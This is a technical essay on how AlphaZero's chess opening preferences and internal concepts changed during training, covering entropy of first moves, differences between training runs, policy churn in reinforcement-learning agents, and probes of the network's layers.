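A move that had drifted up to 10% by chance would have an average target of 8.75%, and one that had fallen to 2% would have a target of 2.75%, so both would move back towards 5%. Under these rules, an even prior stays even until the values begin to differ. That fits the timing, since McGrath and colleagues found that the network's values came to reflect the worth of the pieces mostly between steps 10,000 and 30,000. This explanation follows from the design of the search, but the study did not test it. Researchers could test it directly by taking the checkpoint from step 20,000, replacing its values with those from step 60,000 during self-play, and checking whether the prior on the first move started to change sooner.

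A cut in the learning rate, which the ladder results in ELF OpenGo suggest as another possible cause, cannot have started the change in openings. The first cut in these runs came at step 100,000, long after the openings had changed.

The timing probably depends on the training settings as well. By step 25,000 the network had processed about 100 million positions, counting repeats. With batches half as large, it would have processed 50 million. More noise could prolong the flat period, and a different number of simulations per move could shift the onset. Comparing the step numbers with those of another system is therefore unreliable. The order of events within a run depends less on the units used to measure training, though it may still change with the settings. An example is whether 2.d4 rises before or after the replies to 1.e4.

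### Ten lines of the Ruy Lopez

McGrath and colleagues also plotted six-ply continuations of the Ruy Lopez (three moves by each side), starting with Black's third move. They took the four most probable continuations under AlphaZero's prior and the six most common among human grandmasters. One chart shows the relative contributions of these ten lines during training, and another shows their frequencies over forty years of grandmaster play.

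In the charted run, the network quickly adopts the Berlin Defence, 3...Nf6, after around 100,000 steps, although two of four training runs ended up strongly preferring 3...a6. The learning rate was also first cut at 100,000 steps. The timing may be a coincidence, and a run with the cut at a different step could help show whether it is connected to the network's adoption of the Berlin.

Grandmasters took much longer to accept the Berlin. For many years they considered it slightly worse than 3...a6, until Kramnik used it successfully in his world championship match against Garry Kasparov in 2000.

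The ten lines are among about a quarter of a billion possible continuations. Under a uniform prior, their combined probability would be about one in 24 million. Because the chart shows relative contributions, the ten lines can have clearly visible bands even when the network almost never follows any of them.

A line's relative contribution can also move in the opposite direction to its probability. Suppose the ten lines together have 10% of the probability at one checkpoint and 50% at a later one, and one line goes from 4% to 10%. Its probability has more than doubled, but its contribution to the ten has halved, from 40% to 20%. To recover a line's probability, a reader would need the ten lines' total probability at each checkpoint.

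The selection also favours forcing lines. If a first move by Black has a probability of 50% but can be followed by twenty equally likely continuations, each complete line has a probability of only 2.5%. A different first move with a probability of 20% could lead to a line with a probability of 15% if nearly every later move is forced. That line would make the top four, while the more popular first move might not appear at all. Openings that give players a free choice of plans therefore tend to be missing from such a chart.

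The charts may also leave out lines that AlphaZero favored only partway through training. The table next to them compares the lines' probabilities in the fully trained network with human frequencies in 2018. If the team also used that network to choose AlphaZero's four lines, a continuation that was popular at step 50,000 and later abandoned would be missing unless grandmasters also played it. The one-move plot after 1.e4 e5 does not have this problem, so it could show the rise and fall of 2.d4.

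### From twenty first moves to seven or eight

From 4.32 bits at the start, the entropy of the first-move prior fell to 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits in the three runs of the McGrath and colleagues preprint, and the journal version gives the average as 2.86. The table also converts each entropy into a number of equally likely moves:

| Source of the first moves | Entropy (bits) | Equally likely moves |
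|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, untrained | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero, run with the lowest final entropy | 2.76 | 6.8 |
| AlphaZero, middle run | 2.81 | 7.0 |
| AlphaZero, run with the highest final entropy | 3.02 | 8.1 |
| Recorded human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top-level human games, end of the twentieth century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

AlphaZero began with every opening move and gradually discarded the poor ones, while human players widened their choices over time. Co-author Andrei Kapishnikov, quoted by ChessBase, the company whose database supplied the human games, describes AlphaZero's history as the human picture "flipped". Players in the 1500s opened almost every recorded game with 1.e4, and moves such as 1.d4, 1.Nf3 and 1.c4 became credible alternatives over the following centuries.

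The final entropy of 2.86 bits may be partly due to small probabilities on poor moves, so it doesn't mean that the network rates seven first moves as equally good. The network is trained to predict search visits, and the noise sends some visits to poor moves. Suppose that a prior covers only four moves and has an entropy of 1.87 bits, the same as modern top-level play. Moving 15% of its probability onto the other sixteen moves in equal parts raises the entropy to 2.80 bits, which is inside AlphaZero's range. AlphaZero's prior may not have this shape, but the example shows that a thin spread over poor moves could account for most of the gap between 1.87 and 2.86. Publishing the combined probability of the sixteen least likely first moves would show whether it does in each run.

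### One network and a population of players

The early human figure is based on only 135 games, the McGrath and colleagues sample for 1400 to 1800. If 127 of them began with 1.e4 and eight with 1.d4, the entropy would be about 0.32 bits, close to the reported 0.33. Four fewer 1.d4 games would lower it to 0.19, and four more would raise it to 0.43. Changes of this size would still leave it far below the modern 1.87 bits, so the preference for 1.e4 in the surviving games is secure. It is less certain that those games represent how people played at the time. *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* (2016) notes that before the 1950s people recorded only games they found interesting. If players were most interested in the sharp attacks that often follow 1.e4, quieter openings would be missing from the record.

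The human records also combine many players, while each AlphaZero prior comes from one network. The entropy of a combined record has two parts:

H(all players) = average H(one player) + the information, in bits, that knowing the player gives about the move

If half of a population always opens with 1.e4 and the other half always opens with 1.d4, their combined entropy is 1 bit, although no individual ever varies. Likewise, the 1.87 bits of modern top-level play are an upper limit on the average player's entropy, with players weighted by the number of games they contributed. Measuring individual players would therefore widen the final gap between people and AlphaZero.

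It could also change the historical account. A rise from 0.33 to 1.87 bits could mean that each player came to use more first moves, or that players became more different from one another. Telling which happened requires records of each player's games. *Quantifying human performance in chess* (2022) shows that this calculation is practical today by measuring the entropy of each individual's openings in a collection of 123 million games by 0.98 million players on the website Lichess, with the analysis limited to fast blitz games. The same calculation isn't possible with 135 games spread over four centuries.

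McGrath and colleagues say the reason for the opposite trends is unclear. They suggest that people and neural networks may differ fundamentally, but also point out that the human data mostly record relatively expert players, whereas AlphaZero's data include its play as a beginner. This difference in the data is a serious problem for the comparison. AlphaZero's curve starts at 4.32 bits only because it includes a phase of random play, and there is no record of human beginners moving pieces at random in 1500.

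A fairer comparison would begin at about step 60,000, when the network had already adopted the basic openings. If entropy kept falling from there through the end of training, the contrast with human history would remain. If it fell mostly during the rapid phase, the contrast would exist mainly because AlphaZero's record includes beginner play and the human record does not. Distinguishing these cases requires the full curves, not just the published figures for the first and last checkpoints.

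Human players also have reasons to vary their openings that AlphaZero lacks. *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* (2023) used five decades of high-level games to estimate how a move's popularity, success rate and use by the very best players affected what others chose. Players often showed anti-conformity, a tendency to avoid common moves, and for many strategies a move's success rate had no strong influence. The paper connects this with preparation, since professionals study what an opponent is likely to play and gain from choosing something the opponent has studied less. A 20% share for 1.c4 among grandmasters may therefore partly reflect its surprise value.

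In self-play, both sides use the same network, so AlphaZero cannot catch its opponent unprepared. Its variety comes from the noise, from moves with similar values, and from moves that training has not yet eliminated. AlphaZero's variety and the human population's are both measured in bits, but they have different causes. The measurements support the claim that AlphaZero did not repeat the recorded sequence of human openings. They are much weaker evidence that neural networks naturally learn by narrowing their range of openings while people widen theirs.

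### What famous openings leave untested

Well-known openings have names, human statistics and a large literature, and specialists can judge whether a change makes sense. They are also unusual positions. Players keep returning to the Ruy Lopez because it allows several good replies and they disagree about which is best, so a shift from one reply to another may have no effect on the result of a game. A rise in a move's probability is clear evidence of improvement when it is the only move that avoids checkmate, but the study's main plots contain few such positions.

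All of the positions come from the first few moves, when there may be few captures to make and the consequences of a poor move can take dozens of plies to appear. In positions where a player could take an undefended queen, the prior may well have changed before step 25,000, because the values there would differ much sooner. The flat period therefore applies to the openings tested and can't be assumed to hold for AlphaZero's play as a whole.

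Human games give another reason to expect differences between stages of the game. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) found that, on its measure, entropy generally falls from the opening to the middlegame and rises again at around ply 100, especially for intermediate and expert players. Beginners had the highest entropy throughout, between 6 and 7, while experts were often below 4. These values are not comparable with the first-move entropies above, since even 35 equally likely moves have an entropy of only 5.1 bits. If a player's strength and the stage of the game both affect how varied the choices are, we cannot infer a trend in endgames from a trend in the first move.

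Early checkpoints are also hard to interpret because the network had trained on almost no games that reached the famous positions. If both sides played each legal move with equal probability, the exact sequence 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 would occur once in about 9 million games. Silver and colleagues' AlphaZero played 44 million chess games in 700,000 steps, or about 63 games per step. At that rate it would have played 1.6 million games by step 25,000, too few to expect even one Ruy Lopez by this move order with random play. The network's prior in the Ruy Lopez at that stage therefore comes almost entirely from training on other positions. Once the opening becomes popular in self-play, the network trains on it directly, and a sudden change in the curve may partly reflect this switch.

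The six-ply charts limited to moves that humans have played cannot show an original idea of AlphaZero's, but a plot for a single position can if it includes every legal move, as the first-move plot does. Such a plot covers only the position someone chose, so a new idea on move 12 of an obscure opening will not appear in a plot of the Ruy Lopez.

One alternative is to let the network supply the positions. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), which used AlphaZero to compare variants of the rules of chess, measured the average entropy of the first 20 plies under the trained network's prior. By the rule for multiplying probabilities along a line, the total entropy of those plies is

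H(a₁, …, a₂₀) = Σ E[H(P(· | sₜ))], where t runs over the 20 plies

Here E is the average over the positions the prior leads to. A researcher can estimate this average by sampling many lines from the prior and adding up the entropy at each ply. The measure includes obscure openings in proportion to how often the network would enter them. It isn't suitable on its own for tracking training, because each checkpoint would generate different positions, and entropy could fall because the network reaches more forcing positions rather than because its preference in any one position is firmer. The 2020 paper also used the measure to report that AlphaZero strongly prefers the Berlin, but the later training runs showed that only some networks do.

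A large random sample of positions from human games would keep the test fixed without depending on famous openings. McGrath and colleagues had already drawn such a sample from 100,000 database games to study the network's internal layers. Running a thousand checkpoints on the 30,000 positions in one of their test sets would take 30 million network evaluations, about as many as 470 self-play games require. The researchers could then group the positions by stage of the game, number of legal moves and the gap in value between the best two moves, and check whether the prior in each group starts to change at 25,000 steps.

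## Changes that are not improvement: differences between runs and between updates

Black's replies to the Ruy Lopez (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5) show how much AlphaZero's move preferences can depend on chance. The main choices are 3...Nf6, the Berlin Defence, and 3...a6, which attacks the bishop with a pawn. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero from four random starting points. After a million training steps, the four networks had these priors:

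| Training run | 3...Nf6 | 3...a6 | 3...Bc5 | All other moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% | 4.6% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% | 5.2% |

Runs 1 and 4 strongly favour 3...a6, while runs 2 and 3 strongly favour the Berlin. Chess theorists see no major difference between the two replies, so the split does not necessarily mean that two of the runs found a better move than the others.

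### What a single run can show

A curve from one training run records exactly how one network's preference changed, but it is weak evidence about what AlphaZero's training method produces in general. A researcher who saw only run 1 could report that AlphaZero gives the Berlin 5.5%, while one who saw only run 2 could report 93%.

The total variation distance between two priors is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. It is about 0.04 between runs 2 and 3 and about 0.03 between runs 1 and 4, but 0.81 to 0.87 between runs with different favourites. Averaging the four runs would hide these differences, because the mean prior of 49% for 3...Nf6 and 45% for 3...a6 looks like a near-tie even though each network has a clear favourite. Plotting each run as a separate curve keeps the differences visible.

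In all four runs, the two main replies together receive between 93.5% and 94.8% of the probability. Training thus reliably concentrates probability on these two replies, and the runs differ mainly in how they divide it between them. The first-move entropies of three runs also ended fairly close together, and McGrath and colleagues found that chess concepts developed very similarly inside the networks of two runs.

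Four runs are too few to estimate how often training ends with the Berlin. When two of the four do, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 93%. Agreement among a few runs can also mislead. If each run were equally likely to end with either reply, three runs would all agree a quarter of the time and six runs about 3% of the time. A researcher would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs in one run out of ten.

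One run is enough to show that something is possible. For example, Run 2 alone shows that a network can come to favour the Berlin without training on any human games.

### How search could amplify a small difference

A possible explanation for the split comes from Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, who worked out what AlphaZero's search does to a prior. In each simulation, the search chooses the move a with the highest score

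q(a) + c p(a) √N / (1 + n(a))

Here q(a) is the move's average value in the search so far, p(a) is its prior, n(a) is its number of visits, N is the total number of visits, and c is a constant that sets the weight of the prior. Each visit to a move raises n(a) and so lowers the move's score, which gives other moves a turn. After many simulations, the scores of the moves are nearly equal. Let α be this common score, π(a) the move's share of the visits, and

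λ = c √N / (N + number of legal moves)

If every move gets one extra visit in the count, the score becomes q(a) + λ p(a)/π(a). Setting this equal to α and solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = λ p(a) / (α − q(a))

The constant α makes the shares add up to 1 and is unrelated to the temperature α in QZero. Grill and colleagues show that this distribution best balances a high average value against a small KL divergence from the prior. The weight on the KL divergence, λ, shrinks as the number of simulations grows, so a longer search depends more on the values and less on the prior.

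The formula is approximate because visits come in whole numbers. If the exact solution stays fixed during the search, each move's share of visits differs from that solution by at most (number of legal moves − 1) / (number of legal moves + number of simulations). With thirty legal moves and 800 simulations, the maximum difference is 3.5 percentage points.

If all moves have the same value, α − q(a) equals λ for each of them, and the search distribution is identical to the prior. The search then gives training no signal that favors one move over another, so any imbalance that arises by chance can persist.

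A small difference in value changes this. With 800 simulations, thirty legal moves and c set to 1.25 for illustration, λ is 0.043. Suppose two moves share the prior equally and one has a value 0.01 higher. The formula gives a search distribution of about 56% to 44%. If the network learns this target fully and searches again with the new prior, the better move gets 61%. Each round multiplies the odds in its favour by about 1.25, so after ten rounds the split is about 90% to 10%.

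| Difference in value | Split after one round | Rounds needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.6% to 49.4% | about 95 |
| 0.01 | 56% to 44% | 10 |
| 0.05 | 73% to 27% | 3 |

On AlphaZero's scale from −1 to 1, a value difference of 0.01 amounts to half a point in 100 games. Measuring a single move's value from wins and losses would take about 10,000 games just to reach a standard error of 0.01. Two training runs could therefore easily start with small value differences in opposite directions, and repeated rounds of search and training would turn these into opposite preferences.

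The early lead can also affect later training. Self-play games include the favoured reply more often, so the network gets more training in evaluating the positions after it. If the favoured reply's early value was too high, the extra games should correct it. If the neglected reply's value was too low, that mistake may last much longer, because few games reach the positions that would correct it.

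The noise in self-play works against an uneven prior and pushes it back towards equal shares, as it does with White's first moves. A strong preference therefore needs a lasting difference in value, but the formula suggests that the difference can be small. Suppose that the prior has settled, so that each search returns the same distribution on average. For two moves a and b,

q(a) − q(b) = λ (s(b)/p(b) − s(a)/p(a))

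where s is the starting probability after the noise. If noise makes up a quarter of s, spread evenly over thirty moves, the Berlin needs a value edge of only about 0.018 to keep its 92.8% in run 2. In run 1, an edge of about 0.006 for 3...a6 is enough. Both are worth less than one point in 100 games. This calculation is rough, because it replaces random noise with its average and depends on the assumed value of c.

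The AlphaZero study did not test this explanation. In practice, the network learns each target only partly, and training on other positions also changes its prior in the Ruy Lopez. Researchers could find out when the choice becomes fixed by restarting training several times from each of two checkpoints, with different random seeds. If the runs from step 40,000 split between the two replies and those from step 150,000 all agree, the choice became fixed between those steps. Recording the values of both replies during each run would show whether a small value difference came before the change in the prior.

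Grill and colleagues tested a related effect on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. Their baseline was MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that searches in a learned model of the game. They replaced its visit shares with the exact solution when the system searched, acted and trained. With only five simulations per move, the new version scored much higher over eight seeds, and at low simulation budgets its scores varied less between seeds. With five visits, each move's share must be a multiple of a fifth, so the training targets are coarse and depend heavily on which moves the search tries. The experiment measured scores rather than priors. Most of the advantage disappeared at 50 simulations, so coarse targets are an unlikely cause of the Ruy Lopez split at 800.

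### Policy churn in Atari agents

The four Ruy Lopez priors come from separate runs. Within one run, preferences can also change from one update to the next without any improvement. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports such changes in agents that play Atari video games.

Most of these agents are value-based and have no policy network. In each game state, the network estimates a value for every action, such as moving the joystick left, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest value. The total variation distance for a state is 1 if an update changes this top action and 0 otherwise, so the average over many states is the fraction of states in which the top action changed.

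Schaul and colleagues summarise a whole training run with two further measures. Let W(k, k+1) be the average change between updates k and k+1, and let P be the update at which performance levels off. The cumulative change up to that point is

W(0, 1) + W(1, 2) + … + W(P − 1, P)

and the other measure is the average change per update after P. A run that jumped straight from its first policy to its last would have a cumulative change of at most 1.

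Researchers measured how often a single update changes the top action in two agents, DoubleDQN and a version of R2D2, on 15 Atari games with three seeds each. Both agents keep an older copy of their network, called the target network, to help compute training targets. When this copy was exactly one update behind, the researchers ran both networks on stored game states and compared their top actions. On average, the top action changed in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. DoubleDQN makes about 10 million updates, so at a rate of around 10%, the top action in an average state changes about a million times during training.

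These rates are much higher than experts expected. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 people who work with such agents how many updates it takes to change the top action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the measured figure was about one. The changes also continue after the agent stops improving. In Pong, a simple tennis game that the agent had arguably mastered, the top action still changed in about 5% of states at every update after the score levelled off. The changes in Pong eventually faded when the researchers turned off the agent's random exploratory actions.

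Preferences change much less with simpler learning methods. On Catch, a small game where the player moves a paddle to catch a falling ball, exact value iteration found the optimal policy in ten steps with a cumulative change of only 0.09. A network learning to recognise handwritten digits changed its label for an average image about ten times over its full training of 1,000 to 10,000 updates.

An agent's preferred moves can change so much without affecting its score because many choices make no difference. In Catch, the ball may be high enough that the paddle can reach it whether it moves now or waits. Schaul and colleagues knew the true value of every action in this game, and they followed 1,000 training runs well past the point where the agent played perfectly. The later changes were mostly in states where two or more actions were tied for best, and changes became rarer over time in states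 where the choice mattered.

Churn can also help learning by making the agent try different actions. DoubleDQN still learned well in many games when it took no deliberate random actions after the first 2% of training. When it also chose its actions using the target network, which stays the same for 7,500 updates at a time, performance collapsed in most of them. But refreshing the acting network about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit, so exploration needs far less change than DoubleDQN produces.

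### What causes the churn

Schaul and colleagues tested several explanations by changing one part of the training at a time.

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Several actions have the same effect | Offer all 18 Atari actions in every game, or three copies of each action | Similar churn with the full set of actions, and the copies did not mainly replace each other |
| The best two actions have similar values | Use a learning rule that lowers the values of the other actions | Much less churn |
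| The agent's behaviour keeps changing its training data | Let a fixed policy generate the data after 50 million frames | High churn continued |
| The value targets keep changing | Use the fixed policy's actual returns as targets | Similar churn |
| The network has many trainable layers | Freeze every layer except the last | Churn fell sharply |

They concluded that churn mainly needs both noisy updates and a network in which every update can affect all states. The noise can come from small batches, high learning rates or unreliable targets. Small differences between action values make it easier for an update to change the top action, but the agent with larger differences still had some churn.

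Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn*, describe how training on one state affects another. Suppose that an update trains the value of action a in state s, where the current error is δ. The value of another action b in another state u then changes by approximately

ΔQ(u, b) ≈ η ∇Q(u, b) · ∇Q(s, a) δ

where η is the learning rate and ∇Q lists how strongly each network parameter affects a value. The dot product is large when the two values depend on the same parameters in similar ways. If the program instead stored every value separately in a table, different entries would share no parameters, the product would be zero, and training on s would leave u unchanged.

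If actions b and c in state u have values of 0.500 and 0.498, an update that raises c's value by 0.003 more than b's makes c the top action, even if u never appeared in the training batch. If the values were 0.500 and 0.300, the same update would not change the top action.

Tang and Berseth distinguish churn in a network's values from churn in its policy, and argue that each can make the other worse. Unexpected changes in value alter which actions look best, which changes the policy, and the changed policy then affects the next value targets. Their method, CHAIN, penalises changes in the network's outputs on a second batch of states, separate from the training batch. They report less churn and better learning in small Atari-like games and simulated robot tasks, including for agents with a separate policy network.

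*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) also connects value churn with learning problems. It compares PPO, a widely used method that limits how far each update moves the policy, with a variant that waits for its value estimates to settle before changing its target policy. In a four-room navigation task, the variant changed its target policy only 40 times in 195 rounds and found the best route, while PPO remained weak in one room. This is one small task, but the result suggests that a policy that changes less often can still end up better.

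### Would AlphaZero churn as much?

AlphaZero's prior probably churns less than the policy of a value-based agent, in which a tiny change in value can move all the probability from one action to another. AlphaZero's policy network outputs probabilities that change smoothly, and it learns them from a search that combines hundreds of evaluations.

AlphaZero also trains on larger batches than DoubleDQN. McGrath and colleagues used 4,096 positions per step, while DoubleDQN uses 32 transitions (single steps of play). Larger batches make updates less noisy but do not remove churn. R2D2's batches contain 2,560 transitions, and its top actions still changed in about 6% of states per update.

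In a preliminary test, Schaul and colleagues trained IMPALA, an agent with a separate policy network, on several Atari games. They found rates of change similar to those of the value-based agents, though the changes shrank to zero by the end because the learning rate also fell to zero. The test shows that a policy network alone does not prevent churn, but IMPALA does not use tree search, so the test does not show how much AlphaZero's search helps.

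A falling learning rate makes flat curves harder to interpret. In the AlphaZero runs, the rate started at 0.2 and fell tenfold after 100,000, 300,000, 500,000 and 700,000 steps. For the last 300,000 steps, it was a ten-thousandth of its starting value. A preference that barely moves in this period may have settled, or the updates may be too small to change it much. Restarting training from a late checkpoint with a higher learning rate would help distinguish these cases.

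QZero is probably closer to the Atari agents than any other Go program discussed so far, because its move probabilities come directly from estimated values. But its temperature of 0.081 limits the effect of small changes in those values. If the value difference between two moves changes by 0.01, the odds between them change by only about 13%.

### Choosing runs and checkpoints

Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much the results of training depend on chance. They take two runs of the same method, calculate a divergence D between their policies in each state, and average it over states and pairs of runs:

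V = average of D(πᵢ(· | s), πⱼ(· | s)) over runs i, j and states s

The measure uses the states that the trained agents visit. This excludes states that never matter in practice, but it also means that two training methods may be compared on different states. Fixed test positions avoid this problem. The measure also needs to be reported with a score, since a method that always produced the same useless policy would be perfectly consistent.

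In the Ruy Lopez, the total variation distance between AlphaZero runs averages about 0.58 over the six pairs, but each pair's distance is either below 0.04 or above 0.8. Publishing all six distances would reveal the two groups, which the average hides.

Hussing and colleagues also show why networks with nearly identical values can have very different preferences. Suppose one run values move A 0.005 above move B, and another values B 0.005 above A. If both convert their values into probabilities at a temperature of 0.001, each gives its higher-valued move a probability of 99.3%. At a temperature of 0.1, that probability is only 51%. They prove that if the two runs' values for every action in a state differ by at most κ times their shared temperature, the KL divergence between their policies is at most 2κ nats, or about 2.9κ bits.

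The QED method raises the temperature in states where two value networks within the same run disagree, using this disagreement to estimate how much separate runs would disagree. Across 18 simulated control tasks, it reduced the divergence between runs by up to about a hundredfold and the variance of their scores by around half, though learning was somewhat slower. These tasks involve continuous movements, so it is not yet known whether the method works for board games. If it does, a second value output in one run could help identify the positions where repeated runs are most likely to differ.

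Within a run, the measured change depends on which checkpoints are compared. Schaul and colleagues compared R2D2 policies up to 100 updates apart. The share of states with a different top action rose quickly and then levelled off, generally between 20% and 60%. Policies 100 updates apart did not differ much more than policies 20 updates apart. If each update had independently changed the top action in 6% of all states, 100 updates would have affected nearly every state at least once. The measured pattern fits repeated changes in the same limited group of states.

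Suppose that a move's prior at five consecutive checkpoints is 30%, 45%, 35%, 50% and 40%. The net change is 10 percentage points, but the total path, which adds up all the rises and falls, is 50 points. Keeping only every other checkpoint would give 30%, 35% and 40%. The net change would be the same, but the total path would fall to 10 points and the movement would look like a steady rise. A total path therefore has little meaning without the spacing between checkpoints.

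Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, like those from AlphaZero and ELF OpenGo, cannot show how much of a change happened in a single update. To measure this, a researcher could save the current network at each of 100 points in training, along with the networks from one, ten and 100 steps later. That makes 400 networks, fewer than the thousand that McGrath and colleagues saved for a full run. If the priors one step apart differ almost as much as those 100 steps apart, most of the change is churn. If the difference keeps growing with the number of steps, the preferences are moving in a more consistent direction.

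Comparing the values of moves helps to identify which changes matter. For an AlphaZero checkpoint, a researcher can evaluate the position after each of the two leading moves and reverse the sign of both values, because the opponent is then to move. If the values differ by 0.3 and the prior shifts towards the better move, the network has probably improved. If they differ by 0.005, a shift from 90% on one move to 90% on the other may have no effect on the game's result. The checkpoint's own values may be wrong, especially early in training, so it is better to take values from a stronger network or a deep search and use the same values for every checkpoint.

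## AlphaZero's move choices and the chess concepts in its layers

Between about 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, AlphaZero went from nearly even preferences among opening moves to favouring standard ones. To look for changes inside the network during training, McGrath and colleagues trained probes, small models that read chess concepts such as king safety from the network's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. Many concepts became readable at around the time the opening preferences changed. The network may have needed those concepts to recognise good openings, but similar timing alone is weak evidence for that.

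### How the probes work

A concept here is any function that takes a position and returns a number. One returns 1 if the side to move has both its bishops and 0 if not, while another returns a score for king safety. McGrath and colleagues used 93 functions from the evaluation code of Stockfish 8 and wrote 116 of their own, many of them for specific patterns such as pins, forks and doubled pawns. A program calculates all of them from the board, so nobody has to label positions by hand.

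AlphaZero's network has 20 layers, each with 16,384 activations, or 256 for each square of the board. For a concept with a continuous score, the probe is a weighted sum of one layer's activations z:

g(z) = w · z + b

For a yes-or-no concept, a logistic function turns the sum into a probability. Training keeps the network's parameters fixed and chooses the probe's weights w and constant b to minimize the prediction error plus a penalty proportional to Σ|wᵢ|. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, which makes the probe sparse. Without it, a probe with 16,384 weights could easily fit accidental patterns in its training positions.

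The team trained each probe for a continuous concept on 100,000 positions from human games and scored it on 30,000 others. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the data so that half of the positions had the concept, which left as few as 50,363 training positions for the rarest concept. Every combination of concept, layer and checkpoint has its own probe, so 209 concepts and 20 layers require 4,180 probes per checkpoint.

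The score for a continuous concept is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the true value in each test position, g is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average true value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is twice the accuracy minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and 90% accuracy scores 0.8.

A high score alone doesn't show that the network learned the concept in training. For instance, a weighted sum of the raw input can detect most bishop pairs by counting bishops and checking whether there are at least two. McGrath and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the raw input and on the layers of an untrained network. Random layers turn the 7,616 input numbers into 16,384 activations, some of which may help a probe by chance. The team also trained probes to predict random labels. Those scored zero everywhere,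 so the probes were not just fitting noise.

The raw input already contains the whole position, so a layer cannot add information about it, only make that information easier to extract with a weighted sum. For example, whether a rook can take a queen depends on both pieces and on every square between them, but a weighted sum of the input counts each piece separately. If one layer computes which squares the rook attacks, a later layer can have an activation that is high whenever the queen is on one of them, and a probe can use that activation directly.

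The sparsity penalty can also lower a probe's scores. Each side's piece count is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the difference in material is too, and a probe without the penalty could read it perfectly from the input. Yet in the tests by McGrath and colleagues, probes could read this difference only after the network was trained. They concluded that the penalty limits the probe to part of the input, and that the trained network encodes the difference more compactly in its later layers.

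### Reading a plot of concept, step and layer

For each concept, the team plots the scores on a grid with training steps along one axis and layers along the other, and calls this a what-when-where plot. The table below uses invented scores to show how to read one.

| Layer | Step 0 | Step 16,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 64,000 | Step 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw input) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
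| 5 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The top row and the step 0 column contain two of the controls. The raw input is the same at every checkpoint, so its score never changes. In the layer 10 row, the concept became readable mostly between steps 16,000 and 64,000. The scores in the step 64,000 column rise up to layer 10 and then level off.

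In the final column, the score peaks at layer 5 and falls to 0.30 by layer 20. Someone who probed only the last layer would conclude that the network had mostly lost the concept by the end of training. Stockfish's score for threats shows this pattern in the trained AlphaZero network. The network may use information about threats in an early calculation and then discard it, or its later layers may encode it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

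Stockfish's total evaluation can be predicted from the network's activations after ten layers with an r² above 0.75 from training step 64,000 onwards. Whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move, if it were their turn, keeps getting easier to predict through the layers. Since this depends on a move that hasn't been played, the network must compute at least one move of look-ahead without tree search.

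### When the concepts appear

Many scores stay low until about step 32,000 and then rise quickly. The readability of Stockfish's total evaluation starts to increase substantially after step 16,000 and levels off around step 128,000.

To find out how concepts relate to the network's output, McGrath and colleagues predicted its value v from six Stockfish scores: material, mobility, king safety, threats, space and imbalance, which rates the mix of pieces on each side. Their formula was

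v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + … + w₆c₆ + b)

They divided each score c by its standard deviation so that the weights could be compared, and fitted new weights at each checkpoint. The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. If the weight on material were 0.5 and the players were equal in everything else, a material advantage of one standard deviation would predict a value of 0.46.

In the preprint, material begins to predict the value at about step 16,000, and king safety, threats and mobility follow from about step 32,000. In the journal version, McGrath and colleagues use three training runs and a statistical test, and find the first signs earlier. The weights for material and space are reliably different from zero by step 2,000. Those for king safety, threats and mobility pass the test only after step 8,000 and become large only from step 32,000. The two versions are compatible for these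 concepts because a weight can be detectable long before it is large.

| Change | Training steps |
|---|---|
| Material first has a detectable weight | 2,000 |
| The network mostly learns the importance of material | 10,000–30,000 |
| Standard openings gain most of the probability | 25,000–60,000 |
| Many concepts become much more readable | from about 32,000 |
| King safety, threats and mobility gain large weights | from about 32,000 |
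| The relative values of the pieces approach the usual ones | after 128,000 |

Material clearly begins to matter before the openings change, but the order is less certain for the other concepts. Most of the training steps reported for the probes and the value predictions are successive doublings, such as 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000. If the team tested only those checkpoints, a concept first readable at step 32,000 could have become readable any time after 16,000, before or after the openings began to change at 25,000. The timing for mobility is especially unclear because both versions of the study also state that the value gradually comes to reflect it between steps 10,000 and 30,000.

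The weights also need careful interpretation because the scores come from Stockfish, not from AlphaZero's activations. A large weight shows that the network's value rises and falls with Stockfish's score, but not that the network computes anything similar. A player with more pieces usually has more mobility too, so part of the weight on material may reflect mobility, or vice versa.

### Kramnik's assessment of the games

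Kramnik had 100 games between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints. He studied them before he saw the other results, so the plots could not have influenced what he noticed.

At step 16,000, AlphaZero evaluated material only crudely and went into exchanges that lost pieces. The version from step 32,000 beat it in all 100 games. Between steps 32,000 and 64,000, Kramnik saw the main improvement in king safety. The step-32,000 version underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices and overestimated its own attacks. Against it, the step-64,000 version won 79 games, drew 20 and lost one, and Kramnik thought the later version was somewhat stronger in every respect.

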